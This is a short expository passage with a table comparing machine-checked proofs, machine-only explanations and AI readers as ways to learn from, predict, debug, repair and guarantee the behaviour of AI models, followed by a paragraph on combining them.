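| Purpose | Machine-checked proof | Explanation only a computer can use | AI reader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning what the model has discovered | Confirms a discovery but doesn't explain it | No help | Best suited, if people can test what it tells them |
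| Anticipating what the model will do | Covers only the behaviour in the specification | Estimates how often a defined behaviour will occur | Useful, and easy to test on new inputs |
| Finding a hidden fault | Works if someone thought to specify the fault's absence | Could flag unusual reasons for ordinary answers | Good for finding faults, poor for ruling them out |
| Repairing a fault | Can show that the repair meets a specification | Little help in choosing a repair | Can propose and make the change |
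| Promising that the model will never do something | The only method that gives a guarantee | Gives a probability instead | Gives an opinion |

The methods can be combined. For example, an AI reader could find a suspicious module and propose a repair, and a proof could show that the repaired module no longer affects a certain output. A person would then have to read only the specification. Learning from a model is the one purpose for which a machine's check can't be enough. A linguist who wants to know what a translation model has learned about grammar can't find out from a certificate that the model is correct.
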